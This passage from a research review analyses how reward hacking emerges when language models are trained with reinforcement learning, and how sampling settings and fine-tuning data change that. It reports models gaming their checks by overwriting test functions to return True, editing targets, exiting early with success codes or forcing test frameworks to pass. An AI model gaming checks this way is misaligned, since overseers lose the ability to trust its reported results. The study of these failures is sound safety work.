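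The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Training used the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, while the researchers used the true reward only for measurement. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack. A few lines of code can check the arithmetic, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

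Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with three to eight billion parameters, using GRPO. Under reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzles, although the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers next added a fine-tuning stage of a kind many developers use. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and because the filter was based on the proxy reward, it didn't remove solutions that passed by cheating. About 1.2 per cent of the solutions they kept, roughly 190, were hacks that nobody had planted.

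After this fine-tuning, the models' hacking rate was still near zero. Once reinforcement learning began, several models that had not previously learned to hack did so, some within 100 steps. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 per cent. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. This control suggests that fine-tuning in general did not cause the hacking.

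A hacking rate of "nearly zero" can still give reinforcement learning enough hacks to reinforce. If a fine-tuned model hacked at the 1.2 per cent rate found in its data, a step with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem would contain about three hacks from the start. Training would then begin in the growth phase, with no delay before the first hack.

The demonstrations affected some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, even with the contaminated fine-tuning, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain the Llama 3.1 result, but they don't test this.

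To see whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks, the researchers replaced honest solutions with hacks in the fine-tuning set for three small models, keeping the total at 2,000 examples. The table gives the approximate hacking rates the models reached during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% hacks (100 examples) | 10% or 20% hacks (200 or 400 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80%, but later | 80% |
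| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took off later with 5 per cent contamination than with 10 or 20. The growth laws predict this order if more demonstrations mean a higher initial rate. Contamination changed only the timing for Llama, but for the two Qwen models it also changed the level at which hacking settled, which none of the two-behaviour laws predicts.

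The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20 per cent after training on 15,599 examples that included about 190 hacks, but reached 80 per cent after training on 2,000 examples that included 100. But the larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions. These may have protected the model both by diluting the hacks and by teaching it the task, since a model that has learned to solve the puzzles gains less from cheating.

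The results for Qwen2.5-3B give some support to the second explanation. With reinforcement learning alone, this model learned to hack in about 60 per cent of its answers. When it was first fine-tuned on a set that was 5 per cent hacks, it hacked in about 19 per cent of its answers after reinforcement learning. Training on a few demonstrations of cheating among many honest solutions apparently made this model cheat less than training on no demonstrations.

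Fine-tuning may also determine which exploit appears. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, which hacked only after contaminated fine-tuning, with Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked after reinforcement learning alone. Practically all of the larger model's hacks replaced the checking function with one that always returned True, while all of the smaller model's hacks changed the target.

One puzzle required making 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, which is possible (83 − 96/6 − 10). The smaller model tried a few sums, got 175, wrote that this was the closest it could get, and changed the target in solution.py to 175. The larger model also gave up, then reasoned that it could override the test and submitted an empty expression. The smaller model's exploit looks like an ordinary failure that happened to earn a reward, which may be why it could arise without demonstrations. However, some of the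 contrast between the two models may come from their size or earlier training.

Reinforcement learning in one environment also changes the starting point for the next. The researchers tested three of the contaminated models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and had another model judge whether the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The share judged to be hacks rose from 4 per cent for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 per cent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown. Instead of disabling the checker, as they had before, the models wrote programs that returned the answers to the visible tests. If a developer trains a model on several environments in turn, an exploit in the last one may therefore start out far more common than it was in the original model.

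### Documents that describe an exploit

Fine-tuning on hacks teaches a model how to carry them out and gives it examples of doing so. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports an experiment that supplied only the knowledge. They were using open models to reproduce an Anthropic study. In that study, as they describe it, models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments later showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests.

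The team generated about 70,000 documents, in the style of news articles, research papers and blog posts, describing three ways to cheat on coding tests. One creates an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests run. The third uses a configuration file to make the test framework report every result as a pass.

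The four models trained on these documents were the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its whole training pipeline, and the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS. The models then went through a short stage of instruction tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems where all three exploits worked. The prompts used in reinforcement learning did not mention the exploits.

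The documents clearly taught the models about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the models without the documents. The training changed their behaviour much less. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt did not describe the exploits, they hacked very rarely, and the original models never did.

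Golechha and colleagues describe this in one place as largely no increase in the propensity to hack, and in an appendix as an increase from zero to an extremely small rate. The first description would be enough for deciding whether to deploy the model, but the second matters more for reinforcement learning because even a tiny rate can grow during training.

Both Olmo models then learned to hack in both training runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs, so GPT-OSS was capable of it. The Olmo models had received no post-training before they read the documents, whereas OpenAI had already finished post-training GPT-OSS. That earlier training may have given GPT-OSS a lower initial rate of hacking, or made it good enough at honest solutions that it gained less from the exploits.

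The experiment doesn't show how much the documents contributed to the Olmo result, because the control runs disabled the exploits instead of leaving out the documents. The team had to change its exploration settings before models trained on documents would hack, so knowledge of the exploits was not enough by itself.

GPT-OSS appears prone to hacking in EleutherAI's experiment but not in the institute's. The most likely reason is that EleutherAI fine-tuned it on examples of hacking, while the institute gave it descriptions, though the coding problems also differed. Ranking model families by this tendency probably makes little sense without specifying what they were last trained on and how the environment presents the exploit.

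An earlier Anthropic experiment measured the effect of training a model on descriptions of reward hacking. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents, neither of which contained an actual hack. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and in the other it never does. The researchers trained a small Claude model, Haiku, on each set, then applied a brief round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers.

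They then gave the models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which had a test function that a submission could overwrite. The model trained on the first set of documents tried to overwrite it in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set and 0.01 per cent for the model trained on documents describing an honest Claude. Only the first model succeeded, in 0.03 per cent of cases.

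A safety evaluation would barely detect rates this low. But for a rare exploit under GRPO, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, so raising p₀ from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent would cut the delay by a factor of more than four. If only successful attempts are counted, the documents may have made available an exploit that was absent before.

More realistic post-training removed the effect on overwriting, bringing attempts back to zero or within error of it, though some influence could remain undetected. Hu and colleagues took models that reasoned very little about reward after supervised fine-tuning and trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacks. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those previously trained on text saying that Claude always hacks reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others. Measuring a model just before reinforcement learning can therefore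 miss a difference that emerges during training.

### Would a more cautious starting model help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the starting model close to well-tested behaviour raises the risk of reward hacking. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The versions differed in β (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38), which sets how strongly the method holds the model near its original behaviour. They then trained each version against a reward that smaller models had learned from human preferences. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146, and the version with the highest β was the first to cross their hacking threshold.

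The paper proposes that caution narrows the range of the model's responses, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. The measurements hardly support this. The three versions had almost the same entropy before online training, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. The theory is also inconsistent, since the main text states that entropy falls as β rises, while the appendix proves that it increases.

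The damage figures are also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its starting value and count damage only when the proxy has grown more than the true reward. For the least conservative version, proxy growth minus true-reward growth falls as low as minus three million. This suggests that accuracy in the first batch was zero, so dividing by a near-zero value made any later success look enormous and kept the measured damage low. The penalty during online training also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. One comparison of three settings isn't much reason to revise the conclusions from the other experiments.

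### Coverage

Theorists describe what a starting model makes available in terms of coverage. Roughly, a model covers a response if it gives that response enough probability for sampling to find it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

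where π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the best possible policy once the KL penalty is included. C tells us how much more likely the best policy makes some response than the starting model did. Foster and colleagues interpret it informally as the number of samples one must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance.

For a single exploit, C is easy to calculate. Suppose the exploit has an initial rate p and earns a reward R, everything else earns nothing, and the KL penalty has strength β. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The exploit's probability therefore grows by a factor of

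C = e^(R/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(R/β))

If the penalty is weak, the coverage coefficient C is close to 1/p, where p is the rate at which the starting model uses the exploit. For an exploit that starts at one in ten thousand, C is about ten thousand. If the penalty is strong, C is close to e^(R/β), where R is the extra reward from the exploit and β is the strength of the penalty, because the best policy uses the exploit only a little more than the starting model did. All variants of the exploit that earn the same reward grow by the same factor, so p is their combined starting rate.

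Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound for online preference optimisation, a method that samples from the current policy without deliberately trying new things. In the worst case, it needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to the smaller of C and e^(R/β), where R is now the full range of the reward. They then prove more generally that any algorithm that accesses the model only by sampling from it needs a comparable number of samples, unless it checks a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

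The proof considers a case where only one of a great many responses is good. The starting model produces it rarely, and so does every adjusted version whose parameters don't already point almost exactly towards it. An algorithm can search the parameter space blindly, which takes work that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, or it can draw about C samples and wait for the good response to appear. Better algorithms can use fewer reward evaluations, but they can't avoid the sampling.

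The theorem applies to a simplified class of models in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. It also describes a worst case, where success on other responses gives no information about the hidden one, whereas a real exploit often resembles something the model already does. The bound still explains why 1/p keeps appearing in this subject. When the penalty is weak and other responses give no clues, no update rule can make up for a low initial rate.

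In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study where coverage comes from, measuring it with a profile instead of a single worst case. For a chosen number N, the profile is the share of responses in the training data whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so a smaller share means better coverage. They prove, under certain assumptions, that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage of the corpus, and that coverage can improve faster than the prediction error developers normally track. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while prediction error kept falling.

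The coverage result is reassuring for common behaviours but has little bearing on rare ones. Suppose an exploit makes up one in a million responses in the corpus. A model that misses it loses at most one part in a million on the coverage profile, so it can have excellent coverage and still give the exploit almost no probability. A model can also give the exploit more probability than the data justify. Prediction error on a large corpus is therefore a poor guide to the initial rate of any one exploit, which has to be measured by sampling.

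### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can only make existing behaviours more frequent. If that is all it can do, sampling the starting model should reveal every exploit that training could produce. Nearly all the evidence concerns correct solutions to hard problems rather than exploits.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for amplification. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved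 about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

As training progressed in a separate run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. They also checked how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions. On two competition problems, it gave these solutions probabilities typical of its own more likely responses. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model solved problems that the original couldn't, at every number of attempts they tested. Countdown-Code found something similar: demonstrations from o4-mini gave some models an exploit that reinforcement learning had not produced.

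Using larger samples, Wu and colleagues similarly found that more questions lost a verified solution through training than gained one across the benchmarks they compared. Exploits could be lost in the same way, which may or may not be welcome. Training on honest solutions may make a rare exploit even rarer, and training on one exploit may make the model less likely to use others that were available at the start.

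Several replies argue that the result depends on how researchers train. The best known is ProRL, which found gains from long training on puzzles where the original model did poorly, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining, based on an old Flash game about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B solved none of the chosen problems in 128 attempts at each.

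Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward stalled, as expected when every group contains only failures. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, for about 100 steps, until the policy occasionally produced a complete solution. After they switched back to the pass/fail reward, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed every test for about 450 steps. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

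Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking" and describe a moment at which the model discovers the key strategy, but the jump could have a simpler explanation. Each step had 768 rollouts, so the plateau contained about 345,000. If one program in ten thousand passed at the start, the policy would have collected about 35 successes over the plateau even if that rate never rose. From that starting rate, the growth laws predict a long plateau and then a sudden rise, whether or not there was a single moment of discovery. Partial credit helped the model reach passing programs, which sampling alone had failed to do.

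In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They used an artificial grammar in which short strings stand for single letters, so that "dff", for instance, shrinks to "b". The pretraining data showed one replacement at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to a particular letter, and the harder problems needed more single replacements than the length limit allowed.

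On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems with 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several replacements into one step, a method absent from its pretraining data. Training first made single steps more reliable. Combined steps became noticeably more common only after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500.

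The pretraining data still mattered a great deal. The combined steps emerged when the data included long runs of consecutive replacements. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up the runs but kept the number of replacements the same, the model developed the combined steps less. They then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logical circuits. On the four levels with problems too long to solve one step at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems with 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any with 1,024.

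The reward for this grammar also had a loophole, because it required the right final letter and a well-formed answer but did not check that each replacement was valid. A model could have skipped to the answer by inventing a rule. Reinforcement learning kept invalid steps rare. Rejection sampling produced many, because it trains only on successful answers and copied every step in them, valid or not. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed answers.

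The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would find a correct answer given an astronomical number of samples, so their claim is about realistic numbers. Abdulsalam and colleagues agree that the starting model has to supply the parts of a solution. The groups disagree about whether the starting model must already be able to produce a complete solution in a realistic number of samples, and the controlled experiments show fairly convincingly that it need not. It is less clear how often ordinary training, without specially designed problems, produces solutions that the starting model could not, and the benchmark results suggest that this is uncommon.

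### Exploits that never appear in the original model's samples

Even if training only amplifies what the model already does, finding no exploit in 1,000 answers drawn before training is weak evidence that none will appear during it. When an event fails to occur in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, here 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a training run with 256 rollouts per step would first sample the exploit in its second step on average. To be reasonably sure that a run of 51,200 rollouts has no more than a 5 per cent chance of sampling the exploit, a developer would need about three million answers without an exploit, and the rate would have to stay the same during training.

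The findings on combined steps weaken that last condition. An exploit may need several moves, such as finding the file that holds the tests, working out how the grader reads it and editing it without causing an error. If each move occurs independently in 1 per cent of rollouts, all three occur together in one rollout in a million, and sampling the original model will almost certainly miss the complete exploit. Training might make each move common for separate reasons, and the combination would then no longer be rare. A developer concerned about this would count the separate moves as well as the complete exploit.

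The dispute matters less for many known exploits because they are simple. Any coding model can write a function that returns True. The six models that ignored the open checker in Countdown-Code could presumably have written the code to exploit it, and contaminated fine-tuning changed how readily some of them did so. Before training, such a model lacks the inclination rather than the skill, and a small change in the data, the prompt or the sampling settings can supply enough inclination for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

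## Sampling settings: temperature, entropy, number of rollouts and the KL penalty

How likely a model is to use an exploit depends on how the training program samples tokens from it, and changes as training narrows the range of its answers. Developers influence both the sampling and the narrowing through a few settings, which they usually choose to improve performance on the intended task.

### Temperature

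The sampler divides each candidate token's logit, z, by the temperature T before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

At a temperature of 1, the sampler draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and lower ones sharpen it. Close to zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding).

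Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the one that leads to the exploit has a probability of 0.1 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 1.2 its probability rises to about 0.32 per cent, and at 0.8 it falls to about 0.018 per cent. If the exploit needs three such tokens, the changes multiply, so the exploit becomes about 31 times more likely at 1.2 than at 1, and about 180 times less likely at 0.8.

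There is a shortcut for rare responses. If a response has probability P at a temperature of 1, moving to temperature T multiplies that probability by about P^(1/T − 1). The rarer the exploit, the more the temperature matters. With 256 rollouts per step, the average wait for the first hit changes like this:

| Rate at temperature 1 | Wait at 0.8 (steps) | Wait at 1.0 | Wait at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
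| 1% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 391 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.0001% | about 123,000 | 3,907 | 391 |

A developer who measures an exploit's initial rate at temperature 0.8 and then trains at temperature 1.0 could misjudge how soon the exploit will appear by a factor of ten or more.

The table assumes that wherever the exploit departs from an ordinary answer, the model has one nearly certain alternative. A real model has many thousands of other tokens, and a higher temperature makes those more likely too, so the true gain is smaller. Other sampling rules can cancel the gain. The 95 per cent cut-off that Deng and colleagues used would exclude the rare token in the two-token example at any temperature below about 2.3.

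A higher temperature also makes errors more likely in the rest of the response. Suppose that each ordinary token in a program has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a fatal error at a temperature of 1. A 500-token program then has no fatal errors 61 per cent of the time at 1.0, but only 21 per cent of the time at 1.2. An exploit that needs three rare tokens and 500 ordinary ones is therefore about 11 times likelier to succeed at 1.2 than at 1.0, instead of the 31 times expected from the rare tokens alone. The gain disappears at around 1,600 ordinary tokens, and in longer rollouts the higher temperature makes a working exploit rarer.

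No published experiment appears to have varied the training temperature and measured when an exploit starts to become rapidly more frequent. Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in all their runs. Khalifa and colleagues compared temperatures only in models they had already trained. Their model that hacked after contaminated fine-tuning did so in 96 per cent of its answers under greedy decoding and 85 per cent at a temperature of 1, while the rate barely changed in the model that hacked after reinforcement learning alone. The drop in the first model is in the direction the formula predicts, because flattening a distribution lowers the probability of whatever is already common.

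Several groups have varied the training temperature to improve ordinary performance, and their findings don't fully agree. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The model did better at the higher temperatures, but these also risked an "entropy explosion", in which the output becomes too random to learn from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports early instability at 0.6 and steadier training at 1.2.

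*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) instead recommends a middle temperature. At 1.0, the policy's answers were varied at first but earned little reward, and their variety then fell by almost half. At 0.85, variety grew throughout training. A high temperature therefore doesn't guarantee wide exploration later in training, when the policy may not yet have sampled a rare exploit.

*TGRL* (2026) samples part of each group of rollouts at a low temperature and part at a high one, then uses the difference in reward to judge whether exploring helps on that prompt. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.0 under plain GRPO. With a faulty scorer, the method would presumably count an exploit found at the high temperature as a benefit of exploring.

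### Entropy and its collapse

Temperature acts from outside the model. Training also changes how spread out the model's own choices are, which researchers measure by entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.008 nats when their probabilities are 99.9 and 0.1 per cent.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training in all the runs where nobody intervened to prevent it. Performance on test problems levelled off at the same time. They fitted the two with the equation

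R = −a·e^H + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. Once entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. In effect, the policy pays for its improvement with variety.

The cause lies in which tokens training reinforces. For a softmax policy, a small change in the logits changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

where Cov is the covariance, taken over the tokens the policy might choose. If training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the answers that earn rewards are mostly ones the model already favours. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect and raises entropy.

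An exploit that starts out very rare and then becomes common should therefore raise entropy at first. The rise would be hard to see, because a choice between two behaviours adds at most 0.69 nats to the entropy of a whole rollout, or about 0.001 nats per token in a 500-token rollout.

Entropy collapse can prevent the policy from finding an exploit it has not yet sampled. Suppose that, at some point in a rollout, the usual next token has a probability of 90 per cent and the token that leads to the exploit has 1 per cent. If training raises the usual token to 99.9 per cent and shrinks the others in proportion, the exploit's token falls to 0.01 per cent. The average wait before the policy first samples that token grows from about one step to 40.

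If the rate at which a policy samples an exploit keeps falling, the policy may never sample it. With 256 rollouts per step and a constant rate of 0.01 per cent, 99.4 per cent of runs would sample the exploit within 200 steps. If the rate starts there but halves every 20 steps as the policy narrows, even an unlimited run would sample the exploit only about 0.75 times on average, and nearly half of runs would never sample it. Training for longer would then barely raise the chance of sampling it, unless something else raised the rate again.

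Average entropy is a poor guide to whether a policy can still find new exploits, because the policy can be nearly certain of 99 tokens in 100 and still undecided at the one where an exploit would begin. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on mathematics and finds that their entropy doesn't predict how they rank by performance. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71 per cent of a standard set of problems.

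### The upper clipping limit

Part of the collapse comes from a rule GRPO inherited from PPO. The trainer often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep the policy from moving too far on old samples, it divides each token's new probability by its probability when it was sampled. For a token with a positive advantage, the reward stops raising its probability once this ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2.

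*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows why this limit favours tokens that are already common. A token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before the reward stops raising its probability, while a token at 90 per cent has a limit of 108 per cent, which it can never reach. When the team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, entropy stayed higher and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38. Further changes to the method raised the score to 50.

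*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind this. Clipping upward changes in a token's probability lowers entropy, while clipping downward changes raises it. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), the same change from 0.2 to 0.28 turned a steady fall in entropy into a rise.

The limit affects how quickly an exploit spreads more than when it is first sampled. If an exploit depends on one rare token, and training pushes that token to its limit at every step, the exploit's probability can rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent in about 34 steps with a limit of 0.2, or about 25 with a limit of 0.28. These are rough minimums, because a single large update can overshoot the limit and most exploits aren't reinforced at every step. The limit applies to each token separately, so with a limit of 0.2, an exploit that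 needs three rare tokens can become up to 1.2³, or about 1.73, times as likely per step.

The clearest evidence that these settings matter for exploits comes from the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with models that had read documents about three exploits. Golechha and colleagues had to raise both the upper clipping limit and the number of rollouts per group before any of these models learned to hack. Because they changed both settings, we can't tell how much each contributed. The two GPT-OSS models still didn't hack, so wider exploration evidently isn't enough for every starting model.

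To keep entropy up more precisely, Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain only the few tokens with the highest covariance, those that are both likely and strongly rewarded. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2, compared with 47.2 for a higher clipping limit.

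Later results with Clip-Cov are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, reports that Clip-Cov was the only one of three remedies that held entropy steady. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, however, the accuracy of a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and never recovered.

None of these comparisons includes a count of exploits, but the design of Clip-Cov suggests how it would affect them. Clip-Cov limits the reinforcement of familiar honest answers, but it doesn't limit the reinforcement of unlikely tokens, and some of the tokens in a newly sampled exploit are unlikely. It would start to restrain the exploit only after those tokens had become common.

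### Number of rollouts

When an exploit is rare, doubling the number of rollouts per step halves the expected number of steps before it first appears. What happens after that depends on whether the developer uses the extra rollouts to add more problems to each step or more attempts at each problem.

Using more problems per update makes each update less noisy but doesn't change its average size, so the exploit grows at the same rate per step. Increasing the attempts per problem from 16 to 64 raises the advantage of a lone hit from 3.9 to 7.9. Because the update averages over the group, each hit in the larger group counts for about half as much, but hits are four times as frequent, so the exploit grows about twice as fast.

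| Rollouts per step | First hit | Growth after that, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 problems × 16 attempts | baseline | baseline |
| 64 problems × 16 attempts | four times sooner | unchanged |
| 16 problems × 64 attempts | four times sooner | about twice as fast |

These figures are calculated from the two-behaviour model and leave out the optimiser's rescaling. They agree in direction with Deng and colleagues' finding that more rollouts per problem can make onset earlier.

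Larger groups also make an exploit more likely to be reinforced when the policy already solves a problem most of the time. If honest attempts succeed nine times in ten, a successful exploit in a group of 16 has a 21 per cent chance of appearing beside 15 other successes, which gives it zero advantage. In a group of 64, the chance of zero advantage is about 0.1 per cent. The advantage in the larger group is usually small, because success is common, but it is rarely zero.

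Some methods increase the number of rollouts automatically. The DAPO algorithm discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. On problems the model can't solve, it keeps only groups in which something unusual earned a reward. If the model solved none of the problems and hacked in 0.1 per cent of attempts, filling a batch with 16 usable groups of 16 would take about 16,000 rollouts, and every group in the batch would contain a hack. A real mixture of problems is much less extreme, but the filter still favours any behaviour that occasionally earns a reward where all other attempts fail.

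### The KL penalty

With the KL penalty included, the trainer maximises, for one prompt,

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. This requires r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response, which gives the rule behind the coverage calculation in the previous section:

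π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)

If an exploit has initial rate p₀ and earns Δ more than everything else, its odds grow by a factor of e^(Δ/β). The following table gives its final share when Δ is 1:

| Initial rate | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 60% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 96% | 13% |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 69% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.015% |

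When the KL penalty is strong enough, the starting model limits both how common an exploit can become and how quickly it gets there. For an exploit that starts at 0.1 per cent, halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 changes it from a minority behaviour to the policy's normal one.

In practice, developers often weaken this protection by using a very small KL penalty or none. DAPO drops the penalty, and Deng and colleagues used a default coefficient of 0.001, which by the formula is too small to meaningfully limit any exploit that a run could sample. GRPO also weakens the protection because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the effective gain from succeeding about 2 or more, whatever the original units. With a gain of 2, the 13 per cent in the table becomes 96 per cent.

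Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the formula also implies that responses with equal rewards keep their initial odds relative to each other. If the model solves a problem honestly in 20 per cent of attempts and hacks it in 0.1 per cent, and both earn full marks, honest solutions should still outnumber hacks by 200 to 1 at the optimum. On this account, training can make an exploit dominant only where honest success is rarer than the exploit.

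Actual training departs from this optimum. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from 12.8 to 2.5 per cent, although the formula predicts no change. Training takes many small steps on parameters that all the problems share, so reinforcing or penalising an answer to one problem also affects the answers to others. In the LeetCode models that ended up hacking in most of their answers, the share of rewarded answers that were hacks rose instead.

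The optimum also doesn't describe the delay. In the two-behaviour model, the push towards the exploit is proportional to

Δ − β·(rise in the exploit's log odds since the start)

The KL penalty has no effect while the exploit is still at its initial rate, when its growth is slow. Under the plain law, with a penalty of 0.1 and Δ equal to 1, the exploit takes about 1,150 units to climb from 0.1 to 50 per cent, compared with 1,013 without the penalty. A penalty that barely changes when the exploit takes off can still greatly change the rate it eventually reaches.

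In experiments, the KL penalty affects when exploits appear. Golechha and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with prompts that described the exploits, using penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1, and it learned to hack faster with a lower β. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes a milder hack, very short answers with little or no reasoning, that appeared mainly when β was small.

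A strong KL penalty limits an honest method as much as an exploit if the two start out equally rare and earn the same reward. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the model reached a hacking rate of 49.8 per cent without a penalty. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

The KL penalty may also change which kind of hack develops. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the smaller Olmo model that hacked at similar rates. In the run with β at 0.02, the model much more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem and then hacked anyway. This may be because the penalty covers every token, so a model that keeps its usual reasoning and changes only the last few lines is penalized less than one that changes both. They had only a few such runs and don't claim that the penalty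 was the cause.

The KL penalty can make the policy more likely to find an exploit it has not yet found. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that the usual values of β slow the loss of entropy without preventing it. If training on honest answers is pushing an exploit's rate below its starting value, the penalty keeps that rate higher by pulling the policy back towards the starting model, which leaves more time for the policy to sample the exploit for the first time.

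### Reasoning as a search

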